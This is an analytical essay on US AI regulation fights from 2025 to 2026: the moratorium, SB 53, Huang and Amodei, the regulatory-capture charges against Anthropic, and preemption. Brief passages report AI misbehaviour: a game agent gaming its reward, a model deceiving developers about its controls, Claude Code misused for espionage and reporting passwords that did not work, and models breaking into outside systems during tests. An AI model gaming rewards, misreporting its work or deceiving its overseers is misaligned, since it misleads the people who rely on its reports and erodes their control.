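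Many of the moratorium's opponents were conservatives, and the label "doomer" doesn't fit any of those cited here. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a close ally of Trump at the time, called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said it would keep states from protecting their citizens. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee release. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to senators that it would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products.

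Anthropic was the only large AI company that campaigned against the moratorium, and it lobbied members of Congress to vote no. In a New York Times article on 5 June, Amodei wrote that AI was moving "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year freeze and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He asked Congress instead to require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test them, and said this federal standard could then replace the state laws. He took the patchwork argument seriously but wanted the federal standard first. Albergotti reports that White House staff were already annoyed by Amodei's forecast about jobs, and that they complained at a meeting about Anthropic's lobbying and the Biden officials it had hired.

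Cruz spent the last weekend of June on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who was worried about country musicians. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on copying performers' voices. But it also barred state laws from placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said this might cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July, the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

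He blamed the collapse on outside interests, including China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien point out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed the moratorium. Sacks later gave a more believable explanation, that Republicans did not want to look like friends of Big Tech, which he said had censored them during the pandemic.

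Andrew Ng was disappointed by the vote, and in July he made a fuller case for the moratorium in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (Ng, 2025). He uses "fear mongering" several times, but as part of a theory of how bad laws come about. He argues that while a technology is new, nobody can check what companies say about its benefits or dangers, so lobbyists find it easiest then to get rules that hurt competitors. Regulators later learn more and drop the worst ideas, and in his view a moratorium would give them time to do so.

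Ng's best example somewhat undermines his conclusion. Texas legislators began with a bill that resembled SB 1047, learned more about AI, cut the bill down and passed a version he likes, all within months and without a moratorium. Ng also conceded that ten years was perhaps too long, and suggested a two-year moratorium on only the most problematic proposals. That would have been much harder to argue against than the measure the Senate rejected.

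### Huang and Amodei

In Paris on 11 June, six days after Amodei's article, a reporter asked Jensen Huang about Amodei's forecast on jobs. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. According to Huang, Amodei believes that AI is so scary "that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that it will put everybody out of work, and that Anthropic therefore "should be the only company building it" (Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

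This presents an accusation about motive as a summary of Amodei's views. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had asked for a transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic. The closest Anthropic has come to that claim in public is to argue that, since powerful AI is probably coming anyway, safety-minded laboratories should be among those at the frontier. That argument is self-serving and people may fairly doubt it, but it is not an argument for a monopoly.

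Amodei answered on the Big Technology podcast on 30 July. He called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Huang had misdescribed him, but Amodei offered no evidence that Huang had done so knowingly, as the word "lie" implies. Amodei also said he gets very angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. He said he learned how urgent progress is from the death of his father in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 per cent within three or four years. The story is good evidence that he doesn't dislike the technology, but it doesn't show how dangerous the technology is.

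Amodei also labelled others in the same interview. He called the view of certain "doomers" that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" and "intellectually and morally unserious". When explaining why he had left OpenAI, he said that safety work fails at a company whose leader is insincere.

On 1 August Lichtenberg published a reply from Nvidia, whose spokesperson said that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic's two main public requests were a transparency standard and tighter limits on chip exports, and neither would ban open models. Nvidia had its own interest in the dispute, since open models can run on any customer's chips and the company had taken a $4.5 billion charge that spring after the government restricted sales of one of its chips to China.

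Apart from the accusations about motives, there were three factual disagreements. On *jobs*, Amodei forecast the loss of about half of entry-level office jobs, while Huang said that some jobs would become obsolete, that many new ones would appear, and that companies hire more when they become more productive. Economic history mostly supports Huang on total employment, but it is less useful for predicting whether 22-year-olds will get their first office job in a particular five-year period. Sacks, citing Microsoft's chief executive, argued on the podcast that if AI were about to put 10 to 20 per cent of knowledge workers out of work, the economy should be growing by something like 10 per cent a year, and it wasn't.

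Sacks returned to the subject of jobs in a post on X on 9 August, declaring that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", and that models still needed people to prompt them and check their work. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted this with a survey in which layoffs in July 2025 had jumped by 140 per cent, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoff announcements is weak evidence, and companies may prefer to blame technology rather than poor sales. A forecast with a deadline of up to five years could not yet be judged after ten weeks.

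The rest of the post was about competition. Sacks said that five American companies were competing closely, that open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and that no single company had run away with the lead, as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He acknowledged that the situation could change. Some people had expected one system to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but by August 2025 that had not happened. But many people who worry about AI are worried about competition itself, because companies in a race have less time for safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the bottom".

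The second disagreement was about openness. Huang said anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it in the open, not "in a dark room and tell me it's safe". Amodei called open source a "red herring", because people can read ordinary source code but cannot read a model's weights in the same way. Publishing weights does let outsiders test a model, but it does not show them why the model behaves as it does. Huang's objection to the dark room is also an argument for making companies publish their safety tests, as Amodei had proposed.

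The quarrel over export controls had begun in the spring. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reported that Anthropic had asked the government to let fewer chips go to middle-ranking countries without a licence and to spend more on enforcement. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales", according to Fortune. Customs officers in mainland China and Hong Kong had reported both tricks, though the parts they found were apparently ordinary processors and graphics cards. These cases do not show whether the controls work. Each company stood to gain from its own position, since controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

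### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic critic. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust, but verify" without endorsing any bill. Scott Wiener then added the group's main ideas to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

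The law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and risk assessments, but they can leave out trade secrets. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's emergency office. These incidents include a kind that is new in law, in which a model deceives its developer about how well its controls are working in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls this a world first. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

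SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent catastrophes and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of one, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish their measures for preventing catastrophes and to follow them. SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no compulsory audit and, as Wiener's office stressed, no new liability for harm. A company can therefore comply by publishing and following a weak plan, though supporters hoped that publicity would discourage this.

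SB 53, which was narrower than SB 1047, divided the industry differently. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, before the final votes. Meta, which had lobbied hard against SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking the state to accept companies' federal or European commitments instead of adding its own requirements. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers argued that many state AI bills might unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, and trade groups such as the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against SB 53. Stuart Russell, arguing for regulation, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

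Sacks gave the clearest sign of a change in tone. In June he had blamed a "doomer cult" for the state bills. After SB 53 passed, he said on his podcast that the problem was having 50 reporting systems where the European Union would have one. Going by MeriTalk's paraphrase, he apparently did not think the law was bad in itself. He reserved the harsher label "woke AI" for Colorado's law on discrimination. He also said that separate state reports would burden start-ups. That is a weak objection to SB 53, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, but a fair one to a law like Colorado's, which also covered smaller companies.

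Company leaders could have insulted the same organisations again in 2025. Encode and a sister group of the Economic Security Project sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047, and Nathan Calvin had moved from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm to Encode. If the sponsors' funding had been the real objection in 2024, it should have been one in 2025. This suggests that much of the anger was about the content of SB 1047, and that the remarks about effective altruism were partly a way of expressing it.

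SB 53's narrower text is probably not the only reason it drew milder language. For the first half of 2025, the bill's likely opponents were busy with the moratorium, which would have blocked SB 53 along with other state AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which is about as modest, also drew much harsher language over the following months.

Suspicion about motives also persisted. Calvin revealed in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home in August. The company was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and it said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode, which had supported him in court. Encode denied taking Musk's money. The subpoena also asked for documents about SB 53, which had little to do with that question. About two weeks after Newsom signed the law, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

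## October 2025 to August 2026: the charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

Sacks was answering a speech that Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, had given at a conference in Berkeley about why AI frightened him. Clark published the text in his newsletter, Import AI, on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark 2025) compares people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at today's AI systems, Clark said, find "a real and mysterious creature".

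He reasoned that companies grow these systems more than they design them, and cannot fully explain or predict the results. He recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was supposed to learn a boat-racing game, but it learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more than finishing the race. He thought that language models had the same problem in a subtler form, and he pointed out that AI was already writing some of the code for its successors.

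Clark proposed a mild policy. He wanted companies to ask people what worried them, and people to make companies publish what they knew about those worries ("Force us to share economic data"). But he also said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis would surely come. A suspicious reader could take that as a plan to exploit fear, though Clark said he wanted the transparency rules to exist before the crisis.

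On 14 October Sacks shared Clark's post and wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He did not discuss any of Clark's reasons for being afraid or name a bill.

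The claim that Anthropic caused the state "frenzy" is wrong. Most of the state bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic came round to California's two safety bills only shortly before the final votes. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that the company had caused the states to act.

### The replies of October 2025

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had put its disagreements in a "substantive, fact-forward way". He said it had backed SB 53 because Congress was slow, but would prefer a federal standard. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach"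 that the nuclear industry got. That aim explains the remark about a crisis better than the suspicious reading does.

Others joined the dispute over the following week, mostly with comments about each other. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reported that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", an accusation unrelated to AI policy. Greylock's investment is a better reason to discount Hoffman's praise, since he was asking readers to take his word for Anthropic's character.

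Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. His complaint about California is partly right, though the label adds nothing to it. A safety plan published under California law can be read in every state, and a company is unlikely to write a different one for Texas. That is an argument for a federal standard, which Anthropic said it wanted too.

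Amodei answered on 21 October without naming Sacks. Much of *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) lists matters on which Anthropic and the administration agreed, including a $200 million defence contract. That may have helped the company in Washington, but a company can agree with a president about energy policy and still want a rule that hurts its competitors. Amodei answered the charge more usefully when he said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

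### What regulatory capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He expected industries with enough political power to ask the state for money, fixed prices, and limits on new competitors and substitute products. Stigler found that in the 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

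He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline into the market since 1938. Critics of Anthropic still use this example, as in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in the conservative magazine Townhall.

Later scholars made the idea harder to apply. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that politicians also want consumers' votes, so an industry seldom gets everything it asks for. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserved the term for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. On their definition, an accuser has to say what the public interest requires, then show that the rule departs from it and that the industry caused the departure. They also count cases in which an industry weakens rules that protect the public, so lobbying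 against a safety law can be capture too.

People often use "regulatory capture" for three other things. The first is *ordinary lobbying*, or trying to persuade officials, which every large AI company does. Gizmodo, citing Politico, put Anthropic's lobbying spending at $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's, and noted that OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Lobbying may lead to capture, but spending alone doesn't show that anyone got a rule that harms the public.

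*Raising rivals' costs* is a business strategy that Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983. For example, a change might add $1 per unit to a company's costs and $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals then have to charge more and the market price rises from $10 to $12, the company earns $1 more per unit than before. A company can do this without a regulator. A highly automated company, for example, could agree to a high wage for its whole industry, which would hurt rivals that employ more people.

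The third is *sincere support for a rule that happens to help the supporter*. A carmaker with good brakes may campaign for a braking standard because its engineers have seen the accidents, and it will also sell more cars if the standard passes. Outsiders can't see which reason matters more to the carmaker, but they can check whether it supports versions of the standard that would cost it money, and whether the standard accepts any good brakes or only its own.

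Sacks's charge against Anthropic combines three claims.

1. The rules that Anthropic supports cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
2. Anthropic supports them for that reason.
3. Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI to get them passed.

Even if all three are true, a rule might still be good for the public, and Sacks would also need to show that it is not to prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

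### Costs to rivals

SB 53 was the only safety law that Anthropic had recently helped to pass when Sacks wrote his post, so it is the fairest test of his charge. Its heavier duties apply only to companies above both the computing and revenue thresholds. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a basic report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But very few start-ups train models that large, and those that build products on other companies' models have no duties under the law.

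The covered companies' costs are mostly for writing documents and paying staff to check them. As an illustration, if each company spent $2 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03 per cent of its revenue, which was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. Google's parent company, with revenue of $350 billion in 2024, would pay a fiftieth of that share, so relative to revenue the law is a heavier burden on Anthropic than on its largest rival. The cost is also the same however many people use a model, so it gives no company a reason to raise its prices in the way that Salop and Scheffman described.

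Anthropic did have an advantage, because it had published a safety policy since 2023. A law that matches what one company already does is a warning sign of regulatory capture. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published broadly similar policies before SB 53 passed, so the law suited most of the companies it covered.

SB 53 didn't especially burden open-weight developers either, since it has no shutdown duty. The companies' positions also fit the charge poorly. If the largest developers had designed the law to keep others out, more of them would have campaigned for it. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported the bill, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. The loudest opposition came from investors in start-ups that were mostly exempt.

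The claim about costs applies more strongly to what Anthropic and its allies asked for in 2026. That May, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, called in the New York Times for mandatory independent audits of AI developers. Their article disclosed that Buchanan also advised Anthropic. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a partisan newsletter, called such audits "a textbook regulatory moat", because a large company can absorb a fixed cost that would ruin a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin.

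That general argument about fixed costs is sound, and it is why legislators write thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced that summer, the seven engineers would have no obligations. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the first analysis he saw conceded this but still called the bill awful because a regulator could move the thresholds later. Mowshowitz, who favours regulation, was exasperated. He argued that no law could deal with catastrophic risk and also guarantee that anyone may publish any model they like, whatever the government decides. He is probably right, but Congress can address the critics' worry without that guarantee by setting a minimum in the statute that no agency may lower, as California's legislators did with the $10 million fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047.

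The critics' case is strongest on open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a public letter supporting them. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology site Techdirt, wrote in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, leaving Anthropic as the only major laboratory that had not signed. On 27 July Amodei called for compulsory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he did not call for a blanket ban on open weights. Masnick, whose headline continued "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", saw no real difference between Amodei's position and a ban.

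Compulsory testing would probably burden an open-weight developer more than it would burden Anthropic. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can use filters and monitoring to help it pass a test. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters, so its developer would have to pass without them. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would not face this problem. But the difference in burden comes from a real difference in risk, and legislators would have to decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of open models.

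### Anthropic's reasons

Neither Sacks nor anyone else in the exchange produced a document or witness showing that Anthropic wanted a law because it would hurt competitors. The evidence about motive is indirect, and most of it weighs against the charge. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California to drop the new regulatory agency from SB 1047, which a company planning to capture a regulator would have had reason to keep. Amodei and Clark publicly expressed concern about AI systems with the wrong goals in 2016, five years before they co-founded Anthropic.

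Amodei's most appealing argument is weaker than it sounds. He wrote of start-ups that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them are customers. But a company can want many start-ups that buy its model and few that build a competing one, and his figure counts only the customers.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one journalist's impression, but Sacks had said nearly the same thing in May, when he told his co-hosts that Anthropic's people believed in the danger "all the time". He could believe this and still accuse them of "fear-mongering" if he thought they overstated how soon the danger would come. In that case, the charge would refer to particular exaggerations, and he would need to identify them.

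Some people who fear AI more than Anthropic does also criticise the company. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that its employees are sincere but called the company hypocritical because its existence makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years but proposes to start with transparency rules and add binding ones later. The article calls this gradual approach dangerously naive, because California took from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until September 2025 to pass a fairly light transparency law.

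Anthropic proposes lighter rules than its warnings seem to justify, which is awkward for the company but doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. A company that used fear to keep out competitors would presumably ask for heavy rules. A cynic could answer that Anthropic asks for light rules because it would have to obey them too. The gap between the warnings and the proposals doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, though Congress could reasonably ask Amodei about it.

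Sacks also had a financial interest in AI through his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, which backed Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement in July 2025 described Craft as co-founded by a White House adviser. Gizmodo, which reports this, also says that Sacks and Craft claim to have sold large parts of their AI and crypto investments. Sacks's stake is about as good a reason to discount his word as Anthropic's stake is to discount Clark's, but it doesn't weaken his arguments about queues and start-ups.

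### Exaggeration

In May 2025 Sacks complained that Anthropic had a habit of "making the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", a remark that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quoted admiringly. Clark's speech contains a fair example. After describing how Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, he said of the pile of clothes, "I am sure it is coming to life." The test results he mentioned don't justify that sentence. In a preface to the published text, he explained that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware, and that their behaviour worries him because nobody can fully explain it. This claim is more careful, but a listener would remember the image of the clothes coming to life.

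However, if Anthropic exaggerates what its models can do, the law it proposes would help outsiders show this by requiring the company to publish its risk assessments.

Better evidence came with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and described as unusually good at finding security flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and the company complied by disabling both for every customer. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised a letter against the order. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but "not the unbeatable cyber God that everybody makes it out to be", and that Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by playing the model up.

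Stamos therefore supports a modest version of the claim about exaggeration, and he wasn't hostile to Anthropic, since he was campaigning to get its models back. But if the exaggeration was part of a plan to win favourable regulation, the plan went badly, because the government acted against Anthropic. A few weeks later, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Those incidents made it harder to say that there was no evidence for the general worry, though they don't justify every earlier warning.

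### LeCun and the espionage report

Yann LeCun's charge of exaggeration concerned a November 2025 report in which Anthropic said a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. According to the report, as summarised in the newsletter piece *Agentic espionage*, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing the code to exploit them and collecting passwords, while people stepped in at only four to six important decisions.

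Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun, who was still at Meta, replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

He had some grounds for calling the study questionable. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security teams normally use to check such a report. Outsiders had to rely on the company for the number of targets, the share of the work done by AI and the link to China. Anthropic also included facts that weakened its account. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

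The attackers used Anthropic's own closed product, which is a problem for LeCun's explanation of the motive. A company that wanted to frighten senators about open models would more naturally publish a case involving one. A supporter of LeCun could fairly reply that the report still counts against open models indirectly, because Anthropic caught the attackers by watching what they did on its servers, and the developer of an open model could not have done so. But that point about open weights is true, so LeCun would have to argue that the benefits of openness are worth the loss of monitoring, as he had done well in 2023.

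LeCun has continued to make the charge. In November 2026, he replied to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a released model. LeCun wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports this and Anthropic's reply that it has never sought a ban. Amodei's statement in the video is true, and LeCun did not dispute it in the remarks that Faisal quotes.

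### OpenAI's version

At least one senior executive at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, has used related language. In April 2026 its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic was building its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic had no immediate comment. Dresser wrote the memo to encourage the sales force, and in it she also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue figures.

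Dresser was labelling a rival's marketing. In the passages that Axios quotes, she did not mention a law or accuse Anthropic of seeking one. The label is odd coming from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. Three months after Dresser's remark, Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped to write a petition for international tools to slow AI down.

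### Baker, Amodei and Sacks

In August 2026, Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the All-In podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." Sacks, a host of the podcast who had by then left his White House post, called this "hubristic" and again accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

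Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, replied that the story was "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself, but this is a weak point because his company had denied it on his behalf. The remark is anonymously sourced and second-hand, so nobody outside the conversation can check it. Even if Amodei had made it, it would be ambiguous, because a person may predict a concentration of power without wanting it.

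Baker also argued that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI and data centres, and that he should promote his own industry more positively. If the warnings are accurate, that is a strange reason to stop giving them. In a long post on X on 15 August, Amodei said that his public statements had covered risks and benefits about equally, and that people distrust AI because they distrust companies and governments in general. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered what they promised. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo of OpenAI, who wrote that she disagreed with Amodei on most things, agreed that actually curing cancer would do more good than saying that AI will cure it.

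Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to see every rule as regulatory capture, while many people elsewhere see rules as a limit on corporate power. He called both views too simple and said the effect depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies down and leave smaller competitors better off. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* lists his examples, the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 and testing schemes that demand more of the most advanced models.

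The exemption in SB 53 supports his argument, but the testing schemes support it only in part. Amodei wants the government to test open-weight models "as they approach the frontier", in The Tribune's paraphrase, so the duty would begin at about the time a challenger's model became both a threat to Anthropic's business and a danger to the public. It is therefore hard to attack or defend a threshold based on capability by pointing to who benefits from it.

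He added that open models only partly solve concentrated power, because anyone who wants to run a large one still needs many chips. This answers Baker's suggestion that society should deal with AI's risks by distributing the technology widely. His point about access is good, but publishing the weights still prevents the developer from deciding who may use the model.

Sacks replied on 17 August that any AI regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints. He summed up the disagreement fairly, saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

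Sacks was attacking a proposal that Demis Hassabis had made in July and Amodei had endorsed. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. People compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers have to join. In remarks that Freedom Bunker reproduces, Sacks called the idea of self-regulation a "total fig leaf" for a new government agency. He is largely right about this, because FINRA writes rules, fines its members and answers to a federal commission, and Hassabis's voluntary reviews could become binding.

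### The objections that stand without the motive

The strength of Sacks's objection about delay depends on how long the tests take, not on Amodei's motives. If they take four weeks and a company keeps developing its next model in the meantime, every public release arrives four weeks late, but the delays do not add up from one model to the next. Townhall's column puts the lead of the best closed models over open ones at about four months, so a four-week delay would use up about a quarter of it. A testing queue that grew longer each year would be much worse, but Congress could prevent that by setting a deadline after which a company may release its model even if testing is unfinished.

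Sacks's comparisons with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, which he said take years to approve a product, are inexact. The FDA aims to decide on most applications within about a year, and clinical trials account for most of the remaining time. But AI companies now release models every few months, so even a much shorter delay would matter to them.

Kahn replied to Sacks in Fortune that plenty of regulated industries thrive, and gave the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example shows that rules and competition can coexist, but Sacks was complaining about needing approval before each release, and restaurants do not need an inspector's approval for each new dish. Kahn's argument about China is stronger. China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content,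 and it makes companies register public chatbots with the government before launch, although its officials are mainly checking for political content.

The objection about fixed costs also stands on its own, and Townhall's column offers *liability*, the duty to pay for harm a product does, as an alternative. Audits cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with the harm. The column suggests that Amodei leaves liability out because it "would cost Anthropic". Anthropic's record counts against this explanation, since its proposals for SB 1047 relied mainly on punishing companies for bad results. When the companies proposed to slow down in September, Sacks also brought up liability, which he thought already gave them a strong reason to be careful.

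Whatever anyone's motives, liability is limited because no company can pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company little more reason to prevent a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars than one costing as much as the company is worth. Liability also can't compensate the dead. For ordinary harms, it may well be a better tool than an audit, and a law could use both.

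The objection about who does the testing may be the hardest to answer. Dossier points out that most people able to evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that the tests would cover, or in organisations that those companies and their donors support. If the auditors mostly came from Anthropic's circle, its habits could become the national standard without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their definition requires intent, but it would harm a start-up with different and equally good methods in the same way. Legislators can reduce the problem by paying government testers enough to compete with the laboratories, barring auditors from holding shares in the companies they examine, and specifying what a model must not do while letting each developer choose how to prevent it.

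## December 2025 to July 2026: "doomer", "God complex" and "science fiction" in the fight over preemption

The Senate had refused in July 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, so on 11 December Trump tried to weaken those laws by executive order. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that companies, especially start-ups, would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules, that some states were forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some were regulating beyond their borders. He did not mention catastrophic risk or insult the people who worry about it. But he told the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would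 override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. In March 2026 the White House published its framework for a federal law. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported that Trump's allies in Congress supported the framework but that legislation had barely moved.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force. Trahan's office said that the draft "federalized" the safety laws of California, New York and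 Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum into a ceiling. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "weaponize" the provision in court. Their worry is plausible because the line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, regulates use, but a company may have to train its model differently to comply. Its lawyers could then argue that the law regulates development.

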